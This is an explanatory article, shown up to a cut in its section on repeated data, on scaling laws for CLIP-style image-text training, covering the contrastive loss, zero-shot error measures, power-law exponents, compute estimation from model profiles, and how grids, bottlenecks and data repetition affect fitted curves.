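# Scaling laws for CLIP-style image-text training: how error falls with training compute

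## CLIP training, its error measures and the power law

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training neural networks to match images with their captions. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which described a family of models trained on 400 million captioned images collected from the internet. A trained CLIP model can sort photographs into categories given only as words and find the picture that fits a sentence.

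CLIP models make fewer mistakes when developers use more computation to train them, and the decline is regular enough to fit with a simple curve, called a scaling law. A curve fitted to small training runs gives an estimate of what a large run would achieve. It also helps in choosing between two datasets or training methods, since the one that looks better in small runs may not be better in large ones. Three studies supply most of the evidence. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, fitted curves to CLIP models trained on public data and compared them with OpenAI's models. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used a denser set of mostly smaller runs to compare CLIP with MaMMUT, a method that also trains the model to write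 captions, on three public datasets. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, compared the curves for ordinary CLIP training and a method that uses a previously trained model to give some image-caption pairs more weight.

### How a CLIP model learns

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the smallest model of Cherti and colleagues). The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, or ViT, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. ViT-B/32 is a "base" size encoder with patches 32 pixels on a side, and ViT-H/14 is a "huge" one with patches 14 pixels on a side. The model scales every vector to length one, so multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity,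 which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training goes batch by batch. Radford and colleagues put 32,768 image-caption pairs in each batch, but three are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the batch holds photographs of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each with its caption. The model compares every image with every caption and gets a table of nine similarities (the values here are invented):

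| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| bus photo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| soup photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The contrastive loss, which training minimizes, measures how well the similarities in each row identify the caption that belongs to the image. It first multiplies the similarities by a scale factor learned during training. Radford and colleagues started that factor at about 14 and capped it at 100. With a factor of 10, the bus row becomes 3, 4, 1. A softmax then turns the row into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the results. The correct caption gets a probability of e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / 77.4, or 0.705, and the loss for the row is the negative natural logarithm of that, 0.35. The losses for the dog and soup rows are 0.07 and 0.05, so the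 average over the three rows is 0.16.

The column losses measure how well the model matches each caption to its image, and they average 0.19. The loss for the batch is the mean of the row and column averages, 0.17. If all nine combinations were equally similar, the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. The training algorithm adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise relative to the rest. In this batch, most of the correction applies to the bus photo, which is too close to the dog caption. No human has to label anything, because each pair's caption also serves as a wrong answer for all the other images.

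Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive objective to save compute. They had first trained a model to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image test, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur, not their order. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times faster.

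### How a trained model gets its score

ImageNet's test set contains 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. To classify them, a researcher writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the 1,000 sentences through the text encoder. Each photograph then goes through the image encoder, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The procedure is called zero-shot because the model has not been trained on ImageNet's labels. It closely resembles the model's training, in which, as Radford and colleagues point out, every batch amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class. The zero-shot error is the share of photographs the model misclassifies. OpenAI's best model classified 76.2% correctly, an error of 0.238, and the best of Cherti and colleagues' models reached 77.97%,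 an error of 0.220.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. In Radford and colleagues' tests, the template above raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and averaging the vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, they found that better prompts improved accuracy about as much as using four times the compute. Error rates from two papers can therefore be plotted together only if both papers used the same prompts. Nezhurina and colleagues reused Cherti and colleagues' prompts, class names and evaluation code for this test.

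The other common measure is retrieval on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several human-written captions each. In image retrieval, the model ranks the 5,000 test images by their similarity to a caption and succeeds if the caption's own image is among the top five. Recall@5 is the share of captions for which the model succeeds, and the retrieval error is one minus Recall@5. In text retrieval, the model ranks captions by their similarity to an image, which is easier because any one of the image's captions counts as a match. Cherti and colleagues' ViT-H/14 model scored 73.4% on image retrieval and 86.0% on text retrieval. Some of the remaining error is probably due to the test rather than the model, since a caption about a man on a surfboard may fit many of the 5,000 photographs.

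### Why the curves use test error

Studies of language models usually fit a scaling law to the loss itself. This is awkward for CLIP because its loss depends on the batch size. In the example above, removing the soup pair from the batch lowers the average loss of the dog and bus pairs from 0.24 to 0.15 because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from, even though their vectors haven't changed. Cherti and colleagues used batches of 32,768 to about 90,000 pairs, and over that range the loss of a model that guesses uniformly at random rises from 10.4 to 11.4. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), a study of larger CLIP-like models, has the same problem with a variant of the loss that leaves out the logarithm. That variant shrinks to zero as the batch grows, so an analysis of the raw values can show benefits from large batches that don't exist. The paper corrects for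 this by multiplying the loss by the batch size.

Measuring every model's loss on the same held-out pairs, at one fixed batch size, would avoid the problem, but it would not help much with comparing methods. MaMMUT adds a captioning loss to the contrastive one, and the method of Wei and colleagues changes how much each pair counts, so the training losses are different quantities. Losses on two training datasets are not comparable either, since one set of captions may be easier to tell apart.

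Another reason to measure error on tasks is that people use these models for tasks. Cherti and colleagues argue that tasks are closer to practical use, and they cite earlier work in which performance on the pre-training objective did not always correlate with performance on later tasks. But the result depends on the task chosen. In their study, models trained on OpenAI's data did better on ImageNet, while models trained on public data did better on retrieval.

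### The power law

The basic curve is

E = a · C^b

where E is the test error, C is the compute spent on training (roughly, the operations needed for one image-caption pair times the number of pairs processed), and a and b are constants that the researcher fits to the data. The exponent b is negative, so error falls as compute grows. The constant a, the prefactor, sets the height of the curve. Anyone who goes on to the papers should watch the letters. Nezhurina and colleagues write the law as above, but Cherti and colleagues call the exponent α and the prefactor β, while Wei and colleagues have them the other way round.

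Taking logarithms of both sides gives log E = log a + b · log C, which is a straight line with slope b. This is why papers plot error against compute with both axes logarithmic. If the points lie on a line, a power law describes them, at least over the range they cover.

If the exponent is b, multiplying compute by k multiplies the error by k^b, wherever on the curve one starts. Cherti and colleagues measured an exponent of -0.11 on ImageNet for models trained on public data and -0.16 for OpenAI's models. The table shows what these two values imply, with a shallower and a steeper exponent for comparison.

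| Exponent b | Error left after 2× compute | Error left after 10× compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.05 | 97% | 89% | about 1,000,000× |
| -0.11 | 93% | 78% | about 550× |
| -0.16 | 90% | 69% | about 76× |
| -0.24 | 85% | 58% | about 18× |

The last column is 2 raised to the power 1/|b|, the factor by which compute must grow to halve the error. Researchers care about the second decimal of the exponent because halving the error takes about a seventh of the compute at -0.16 that it takes at -0.11. Rounding alone therefore makes the factor imprecise. An exponent that rounds to -0.11 could be anything from -0.105 to -0.115, which corresponds to factors from about 740 down to about 410, even before accounting for measurement uncertainty.

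In Cherti and colleagues' runs, a ViT-B/32 that processed 3 billion pairs had an ImageNet error of 0.426. A ViT-H/14 that processed 34 billion pairs had an error of 0.220 and used about 290 times as much compute, going by their published figures for compute per pair. With an exponent of -0.11, that increase should leave 54% of the error, and it left 52%. Another tenfold increase would lower the error from 0.220 to about 0.17, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. Each tenfold increase gains fewer percentage points than the last, even while the power law holds.

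An error rate can follow this power law only over a limited range of compute. At very low compute the formula gives an error above 100%, and as compute grows without limit the error approaches zero, which is implausible for a test that includes ambiguous images. Some later fits therefore add constants for the two ends of the range, including a minimum error.

### How a public study became possible

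Power laws were familiar in deep learning before CLIP. In a Baidu study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four, with exponents between -0.07 and -0.35, where most theory had predicted -0.5 or -1. They also reported that better architectures reduced error without changing the exponent, so a dataset or training method that improved CLIP's exponent would do something that architecture changes did not do in their experiments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then found that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and compute, some of them holding over more than seven orders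 of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about -0.05 in the sign convention used here, but it can't be ranked against CLIP's -0.11 because it describes a loss rather than a share of wrong answers.

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained image classifiers with between five million and two billion parameters. Error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute and flattened at both ends. Their largest dataset, with nearly three billion labelled images, was private to Google. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had already plotted an early version of the CLIP curve, from five models spanning a 44-fold range of compute. The error averaged over 39 tests lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, though individual tests were much noisier. This was limited evidence, because there were only five models and nobody outside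 OpenAI could train on the same data. The larger efforts that followed mostly used private datasets too, often with training in several stages.

Two public releases changed this, one of data and one of code. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an open collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs from the web, 2.32 billion of them in English. The collection was filtered with one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to keep pairs whose image and text the model scored as similar, so OpenAI's private training data had some influence on the public data. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of CLIP training. The documentation of *open clip* reports that, on the same 15 million images, a model trained with the open code reached 32.7% accuracy on ImageNet and OpenAI's reached 31.3%.

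With these, Cherti and colleagues could train 29 models of five sizes, using about a million GPU-hours, and publish them all. Their conference slides for *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* list three uses for the resulting curves: predicting larger models, choosing a model size for a given budget, and comparing architectures, datasets and losses. Both of the 2025 studies used scaling curves for comparison.

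## Estimating training compute from a model profile

Drawing a scaling curve requires a compute figure for every training run. Cherti and colleagues plot compute on the horizontal axis as "GMAC per sample x samples seen", where a sample is one image-caption pair. A GMAC is a billion multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These operations make up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network.

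### What the profiler counts

OpenCLIP's developers count a model's operations with a short script called a profiler, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The script builds the model, runs it on one dummy image and one dummy caption, and adds up the operations at each step. The image is the size the model expects, usually 224 pixels on a side, and the caption is 77 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their content doesn't affect the count, because a transformer does the same arithmetic on any input of the same length, and CLIP pads short captions to 77 tokens. The script then counts each encoder separately and writes all the counts to a table, along with the number of parameters. mlfoundations, the group that hosts OpenCLIP's code, publishes such a table as model_profile.csv, so most researchers only have to look up a row.

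The count covers one forward pass, which turns an image and a caption into two vectors. It leaves out the loss, the backward pass that computes how to change the weights, the weight update, and the time spent reading images from disk or moving data between GPUs. It also leaves out most minor steps inside the network, such as activation functions, which add little arithmetic.

The count for ViT-L/14 is easy to reproduce by hand. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 256 patches, and the model adds one summary token, making 257 tokens. The image encoder has 24 layers with about 12.6 million weights each, or 302 million in total. It uses every weight once per token, which comes to 77.6 GMAC. Attention, the step that compares every token with every other, adds 3.2 GMAC, and turning the patches into vectors adds 0.15. The total is 81.0 GMAC, and Cherti and colleagues list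 81.1 for this encoder. The same method gives 6.6 GMAC for the text encoder, so one image-text pair takes 87.7 GMAC, compared with their published figure of 87.73.

The number of parameters is a poor substitute for a count of operations per image-text pair. Researchers who train language models often estimate compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, but a CLIP model has two encoders that process different numbers of tokens. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters (151 and 150 million), but ViT-B/16 needs 2.8 times as many operations per pair because halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches.

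### From one pair to a whole run

The largest run in Cherti and colleagues' study trained ViT-H/14 on 34 billion samples. At 190.97 GMAC per image-text pair, that comes to 6.5 × 10¹² GMAC. This is the value on their horizontal axis, but it needs further conversion to give the number of operations the GPUs performed.

A multiply-accumulate consists of one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for the forward passes of ViT-H/14. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input x by its weights W. In the backward pass, it receives a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's output. The layer multiplies this gradient by W to get the gradient for the layer before it, and by x to get the correction to its own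 weights. Each product is as large as the one in the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations as the forward passes alone, or 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. The weight update adds almost nothing because it happens only once per batch of 79,104 pairs.

The last column of this table gives FLOP figures calculated here by applying the same conversion to all six model sizes in Cherti and colleagues' profile table. Cherti and colleagues did not train every size for that long.

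| Model | Parameters | GMAC per pair | Training FLOP for 34 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 7.40 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 20.57 | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 87.73 | 1.8 × 10²² |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 190.97 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| ViT-g/14 | 1.37 billion | 290.74 | 5.9 × 10²² |
| ViT-G/14 | 2.54 billion | 532.92 | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The factor of two is easy to miss. The counting function in OpenCLIP's script has "flop" in its name, but it counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation rather than two, so the script labels the result "gmacs". A user on PyTorch's developer forum pointed out the same problem in another counter, in the thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*. Doubling that counter's output made it match the counter in XLA, a compiler for machine learning. The profiler in DeepSpeed, a library for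 training large models, counts floating-point operations and multiply-accumulates separately.

The number of samples seen can also be uncertain. Cherti and colleagues give 34 billion for their ViT-H/14, but Wortsman (2023), in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*, gives 32 billion (16 passes over LAION-2B) for what is evidently the same model. Wortsman also reports a training speed of 42 pairs per second on each GPU. At that speed, the run's 229,665 GPU-hours would cover 34.7 billion pairs, which supports the higher figure. The choice of figure changes the compute estimate by 6% and, with an exponent of -0.11, the expected error by less than 1%.

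### Which mistakes change the exponent

Since the plots use forward-pass GMAC, one might worry that the missing factor of six distorts the scaling law. It doesn't distort the exponent. Suppose the true compute is k times the plotted compute C for every run, and call it C′ = kC. Then

E = a · C^b = a · k^(-b) · (C′)^b

Changing the unit of compute changes the prefactor but not the exponent b, so on logarithmic axes the line shifts sideways and keeps its slope. For models trained on LAION data, Cherti and colleagues fitted E = 5.86 · C^(-0.11), with C in GMAC. Converting from GMAC to training FLOP uses k = 6 × 10⁹, which raises the prefactor to about 70. Both versions predict an error of 0.228 for the ViT-H/14 run, where the measured error was 0.220.

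A mistake in the compute count that grows or shrinks with scale changes the fitted exponent. Cherti and colleagues' runs span a compute range of about 290 to 1. If the count were right for the smallest run but drifted gradually to twice the true value for the largest, the range would appear to be 580 to 1. The same fall in error would be spread over this wider range, so an exponent of -0.11 would come out as -0.098. If the count instead drifted to half the true value for the largest run, the exponent would come out as -0.125.

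Leaving out the text encoder is a realistic mistake of this kind, since many vision papers list operations for the image encoder only. The text encoder accounts for about 40% of the operations in ViT-B/32 and 12% in ViT-H/14. Cherti and colleagues trained both models on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, and their ImageNet errors were 0.335 and 0.220. With both encoders counted, the larger model used 26 times the compute, so the slope between the two points is ln(0.220/0.335) / ln(26), or -0.129. With only the image encoders counted, the compute ratio is 38 and the slope is -0.115. The published exponent of -0.11 differs from -0.129 because it is a fit to more runs.

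### A second profile table

Nezhurina and colleagues report each model's compute in GFLOPs per forward pass. Their training compute totals also leave out the backward pass. ViT-L/14 uses 168.61 GFLOPs per pair, and they list 5.18 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs for a run on 3.07 billion samples, which is the per-pair figure multiplied by the number of samples.

Their figures should be twice those of Cherti and colleagues, but all of them are a little lower. The cause is probably attention. Newer versions of PyTorch carry out the comparison between tokens in a single combined operation, which some profilers don't recognise and leave out. Neither paper discusses this, but the gap is almost exactly what the missing step would cost, as a calculation from the published widths and depths shows:

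| Model | Twice the GMAC of Cherti and colleagues | GFLOPs of Nezhurina and colleagues | Gap | Cost of comparing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 14.80 | 14.54 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 41.14 | 39.51 | 1.63 | 1.58 |
| ViT-L/14 | 175.46 | 168.61 | 6.85 | 6.71 |
| ViT-H/14 | 381.94 | 370.28 | 11.66 | 11.40 |

The gap is between 2% and 4% and doesn't grow steadily with model size, so it has almost no effect on an exponent. The compute ratio between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 is 25.8 in one table and 25.5 in the other. The units matter more when both studies are on one plot. Without conversion, the models of Cherti and colleagues would appear to have used about half their actual compute. At an exponent of -0.11, that is equivalent to lowering their error by 7%.

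In the newer table, the row for the MaMMUT model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder looks wrong. It lists 290.52 million parameters and 79.7 GFLOPs. The versions with larger and smaller patches have 183 and 181 million parameters and require 26.91 and 63.54 GFLOPs, so this one should have a similar number of parameters and require about 53 GFLOPs. The most likely explanation is that the row is mislabelled and describes a model with a wider text encoder. The paper includes a CLIP model of that kind, ViT-B-16-text-plus, which has the same image encoder. Captioning adds a known number of parameters and operations to ViT-L/16, whose text encoder has the same width. Adding the same amounts to ViT-B-16-text-plus gives 290.7 million parameters and 79.8 GFLOPs, close to the figures in the row.

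If that is right, they trained the wider model, and its compute figure is correct. If they trained the narrower one, the figure is about 50% too high. Two of the 27 MaMMUT runs on the compute frontier (the runs with the lowest error for their compute) use this model. Both are in the middle of the compute range, where a wrong compute figure tilts the fitted curve less than at the ends.

### GPU hours as an alternative

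Counting hours instead of operations would avoid these conversions. Laboratories also pay for hours, and hours include the time spent on everything the profiler omits. But they depend heavily on how efficiently a particular run used its machines.

Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on 34 billion samples three times, each time with a different LAION dataset. The LAION-400M run took 11,177 GPU-hours and the LAION-2B run took 42,307, although both used the same number of operations. The LAION-400M run used 128 GPUs for 87 hours, with each GPU processing 256 pairs at a time. The LAION-2B run used 824 GPUs for 51 hours, with 96 pairs on each. It had 6.4 times as many GPUs but was only 1.7 times as fast, probably because the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

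Ranking models by GPU-hours can even put them in the wrong order of training compute. On LAION-80M, the smallest dataset, a ViT-B/16 run needed 2.8 times as many operations as the third ViT-B/32 run, which was the same length, but took 27% fewer GPU-hours (24,032 versus 32,953). Both runs used 344 GPUs and the same batch size.

The slope between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B shows what this does to a scaling law. The errors stay the same and only the measure of compute changes:

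| Measure of compute | ViT-H/14 relative to ViT-B/32 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 25.8× | -0.129 |
| GPU hours, as recorded | 5.4× | -0.248 |
| GPU hours, if ViT-B/32 had taken 11,177 | 20.5× | -0.139 |

Halving the error appears to take 16 times the compute when compute is measured in recorded hours, but about 210 times when it is measured in operations. Most of the difference comes from the slow ViT-B/32 run, which took many hours for the number of operations it performed. Hours and operations would give similar slopes if every model ran equally efficiently, but big models tend to keep GPUs busier than small ones do, which makes curves based on hours look too steep.

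Changing hardware causes further trouble. Nezhurina and colleagues used both A100 and H100 GPUs, and an hour on the newer H100 buys more operations. Energy figures don't help, because in both papers they appear to be hours multiplied by a fixed power: 350 watts per A100 in the older study, and 250 watts per A100 and 700 per H100 in the newer one. (The newer paper gives its totals in megawatt-hours, but they only make sense as kilowatt-hours.)

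GPU-hours are still useful for checking a compute estimate. The ViT-H/14 run used 3.9 × 10²² FLOP over 229,665 GPU-hours, or 47 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is about 15% of an A100's rated maximum for this kind of arithmetic, which is low but plausible. A result above 100% would have revealed a mistake in the count.

### Where profile times samples goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the model processes every training pair exactly as it processed the profiler's dummy pair. This was roughly true of the runs behind the curves in Cherti et al. and Nezhurina et al., but it often isn't true of other models that someone might add to the plot.

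The largest errors come from methods that show the model only part of each image. The ViT-G/14 that Wortsman describes processed 32 billion samples with half of each image's patches dropped at random, a technique known as FLIP (Fast Language-Image Pre-training). Multiplying the profile's 533 GMAC per pair by the number of samples gives 1.7 × 10¹³ GMAC. But dropping half the patches roughly halves the image encoder's compute and leaves the text encoder's unchanged. A layer-by-layer estimate gives about 290 GMAC per pair, or 9.3 × 10¹² GMAC for this phase.

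Using the uncorrected figure would badly distort a scaling curve. At the end of this phase, the ViT-G/14 had an ImageNet error of 0.209, against 0.220 for the ViT-H/14. The slope between the two models is -0.053 with the uncorrected compute and -0.144 with the corrected compute, so someone who used the uncorrected figure might well conclude that scaling had stalled. Even with the correction, two runs so close together can't give a reliable exponent, and these two also differed in batch size and learning rate.

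The developers then tuned the model on complete images in three runs, totalling about 6.7 billion samples, and averaged the resulting weights. This added about 3.6 × 10¹² GMAC. The safe procedure is to calculate the operations per pair for each phase as it was run, multiply by the number of samples in that phase, and add the phases together. Using training speed instead would have overstated the savings from dropping patches. The model trained at 46.9 pairs per second per GPU with patches dropped and 20.4 without, a factor of 2.3, but the operations differed by a factor of only 1.8. Dropping patches had also freed memory, which let each GPU process more pairs at once.

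Li, Wang and Xie (2023) reduced the compute per sample further in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*. They found that the larger the model, the fewer tokens per sample it needs to train without a severe loss of accuracy. Using this law, they reached 69.3% on ImageNet in four days on a single machine with eight A100s, or 768 GPU-hours. Cherti and colleagues' ViT-L/14 took 6,717 GPU-hours to reach the same accuracy, after 3 billion samples from LAION-400M. GPU-hours are an unreliable measure, but most of this ninefold reduction is probably real, because the GPU-hours for ViT-B/32 runs of the same length differed by less than fourfold at worst.

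If large models tolerate shorter inputs better, developers will shorten inputs most for large models. A compute estimate that ignores this shortening will then be too high mainly at the upper end of the scaling curve, which makes the curve look shallower than it is.

Changes in resolution cause a similar error. For ViT-L/14, raising the image size from 224 to 336 pixels increases the image encoder's compute from 81.1 to 191.1 GMAC, according to Cherti and colleagues. The profiler uses the finished model's input size, even if most of the training used a different one. OpenAI trained its best CLIP model for 32 epochs at 224 pixels and one more at 336. Multiplying the 336-pixel profile by all 33 epochs gives more than twice the actual compute.

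Frozen encoders affect only the conversion to training FLOP. Some projects start with a trained image encoder and train only the text encoder. The image encoder then needs no backward pass, so the factor of three applies only to the text encoder. For ViT-L/14, the total is 81.1 + 3 × 6.6, or 101 GMAC per pair, compared with 263 for full training. It falls further if the developers compute the image vectors once and store them. A fair comparison with a model trained from scratch should also include the compute used to train the frozen encoder.

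Extra passes need case-by-case treatment. MaMMUT runs its text network a second time to write captions, and Nezhurina and colleagues' profile includes that pass. If a method uses a separate reference model during training, as in the study by Wei and colleagues, the profile of the trained model does not include the reference model's compute. Some runs, such as the ViT-G/14 run, also repeat part of the forward pass to save memory. A scaling law can reasonably leave out this repetition because it does not affect what the model learns, though it does add to GPU hours.

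The profile also omits the table of similarities between all the images and captions in a batch, because the profiler processes one pair at a time. With a batch of 32,768 and vectors of 512 numbers, filling in the table takes 0.017 GMAC per pair. This is 0.2% of what ViT-B/32 needs for everything else, and the share is smaller for larger models, but it stays small only if the GPUs divide the work. If each of 128 GPUs computed the whole table, it would take 2.1 GMAC per pair, or 29% of the model's own count, and 4 gigabytes of memory on every GPU. In OpenCLIP's version, each GPU compares only its own images and captions with the rest of the batch, which cuts the memory to 64 megabytes and gives the same gradients.

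## Choosing model sizes, numbers of samples and training settings

The same amount of compute can train a small model on many image-caption pairs or a large model on few, and the choice affects accuracy. Three of Cherti and colleagues' runs on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, used almost the same compute, between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10¹¹ GMAC. ViT-B/32 reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet after 34 billion samples, ViT-B/16 reached 68.1% after 13 billion, and ViT-L/14 reached 68.9% after 3 billion.

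A scaling law should describe the lowest error achievable with each amount of compute. Researchers therefore train a grid of model sizes and run lengths, and fit the curve to the runs with the lowest error for their compute. If the grid lacks the best combination, the curve is too high. With only ViT-B/32 in the grid, the error at this amount of compute would be 0.335 instead of 0.311. If the grid's errors are too high by the same factor at every amount of compute, only the prefactor is wrong. The curve is too steep if the factor is larger at low compute, and too shallow if it is larger at high compute.

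### Two grids

| | Cherti and colleagues | Nezhurina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model configurations | 5, from B/32 to g/14 | 15, from S/32 to H/14 |
| Samples seen | 3, 13 and 34 billion | 11 counts, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion |
| Unique samples | 80 million, 400 million, 2.3 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Passes over the data | 1.3 to 425 | 2.2 at most |
| Compute of the largest run relative to the smallest | about 290× | about 160,000× |
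| Batch size | 32,768 to 90,112 | 512 to 91,136 (lowest-error runs) |

Cherti and colleagues ran 27 training runs, covering B/32, B/16 and L/14 at every combination of run length and dataset. They had enough compute for only one run each of H/14 (34 billion samples) and g/14 (13 billion), both on LAION-2B, so the high-compute end of their curve depends on very few runs. The g/14 run used 42% less compute than the H/14 run, even though g/14 is the larger model. They acknowledge that their sampling is sparse.

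Nezhurina and colleagues combined five encoder sizes (S, M, B, L and H) with patches of 32, 16 and 14 pixels. Smaller patches raise the compute per image-text pair, so varying them gives compute levels between those of the encoder sizes. If every model trains once at each of the eleven training lengths, the nine shortest lengths together take only 22% of the compute. But the largest run used about an eleventh of the compute of Cherti and colleagues' H/14. On DFN, one of Nezhurina and colleagues' three datasets, they went no further than L/14 and about 300 million samples.

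Even a dense grid of training runs has a smallest model and a longest run, and both limits make the best model size look larger than it is. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), a study of CLIP-style models that match sound recordings with captions, describes both problems. In its short runs the smallest model always did best, so a still smaller one might have done better. At high compute, a smaller model trained on more samples might have done best, but the grid contained no run long enough to test this. Nezhurina and colleagues' grid shows signs of both problems. All their lowest-error CLIP runs with fewer than 12.8 million samples used an S model, the smallest they had. Above about 4 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, all the lowest-error runs had the maximum length.

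### Bottlenecks

Adding more of one ingredient helps little when another is in short supply, as Cherti and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies show. The numbers of passes in this table are calculated here from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Samples seen | Passes | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-80M | 3 billion | 38 | 51.9% | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| | 13 billion | 163 | 56.5% | 60.2% | 64.0% |
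| | 34 billion | 425 | 56.4% | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| LAION-400M | 3 billion | 7 | 57.1% | 62.7% | 69.3% |
| | 13 billion | 32 | 63.2% | 67.0% | 73.1% |
| | 34 billion | 84 | 64.1% | 69.0% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B | 3 billion | 1.3 | 57.4% | 61.8% | 68.9% |
| | 13 billion | 5.6 | 62.5% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| | 34 billion | 15 | 66.5% | 70.2% | 75.2% |

After training on 13 billion samples, B/32 scored no higher with a dataset of 2 billion unique samples than with one of 400 million (62.5% against 63.2%). After 34 billion, it scored 2.4 points higher with the larger dataset (66.5% against 64.1%). A comparison at 13 billion alone would have missed this benefit.

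The runs also differed in batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), which complicates the comparison. At 13 billion samples, the LAION-400M run used batches of 86,016 pairs, and the LAION-2B run used batches of 32,768 with half the learning rate. At 34 billion, the LAION-2B run had the bigger batches and the higher rate. In a control run on LAION-400M with the smaller batch, B/32 scored 62.9% after 13 billion samples. That cuts the larger dataset's deficit from 0.7 to 0.4 points but doesn't remove it. At 34 billion, the bigger batches may account for about half a point of LAION-2B's 2.4-point lead, which is too little to explain the bottleneck.

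It is less clear whether more unique data helps B/16. Cherti and colleagues report that this model didn't benefit at 13 billion samples either, but its ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.1%. Batch size differed here too and could explain about half of the rise.

The smaller dataset limited L/14. On LAION-400M, increasing the number of samples seen in training from 13 to 34 billion added 0.9 points on ImageNet and only 0.2 on MS-COCO image retrieval. On LAION-2B, the same increase added 2.1 and 1.9 points.

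A bottleneck changes the exponent when it affects one end of the range more than the other. For B/32, the slope between the runs with 3 and 34 billion samples is -0.040 on LAION-80M, -0.073 on LAION-400M and -0.099 on LAION-2B, although the model and compute are the same in all three cases. A researcher who had only LAION-80M would think that training B/32 with more compute hardly reduces error.

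Model size can also be the bottleneck. When Nezhurina and colleagues drew a separate curve for each model size, the large models did worse than small ones at low compute because they had seen too few samples. At high compute, the small models levelled off. The fitted law follows the lower edge of these curves, so fitting it requires models that are neither too large nor too small for each compute budget.

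### Repeated data

A run on LAION-80M with 34 billion samples shows the model each pair 425 times, and the model presumably learns less from it each time. If the longest runs in a grid also repeat their data the most, repetition flattens the curve at the high-compute end. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs of up to 3.07 billion samples for this reason, and they attribute an overprediction at 12.8 billion samples to repeated data.

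Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, gave the first account of how repeating data affects CLIP training specifically. They trained ViT-B/32 models for between 32 and 640 million samples, using a pool of 128 million web pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data. Some models trained on the whole pool and others on only the best tenth, selected with a CLIP similarity threshold like the one behind the LAION datasets. After 128 million samples, or ten passes over the filtered pairs, the models trained on filtered data scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, the models trained on the whole pool did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, but each pair in the full pool only three or four times.

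To model this, Goyal and colleagues began with a law in samples seen rather than compute, E = a · n^b + d, where d is an error floor. They assumed that the exponent shrinks with every pass over the same data:

b_k = b · (1/2)^((k-1)/τ)

Here b_k is the exponent during the k-th pass, and τ is a half-life, the number of passes after which the exponent has halved. The error after k passes over n pairs is then

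E = a · n^(b_1) · 2^(b_2) · (3/2)^(b_3) · … · (k/(k-1))^(b_k) + d

Each factor covers one pass. The second pass doubles the number of samples seen, so its factor is 2 raised to that pass's exponent. The third pass multiplies the number by 3/2, so its factor is 3/2 raised to the third pass's exponent.

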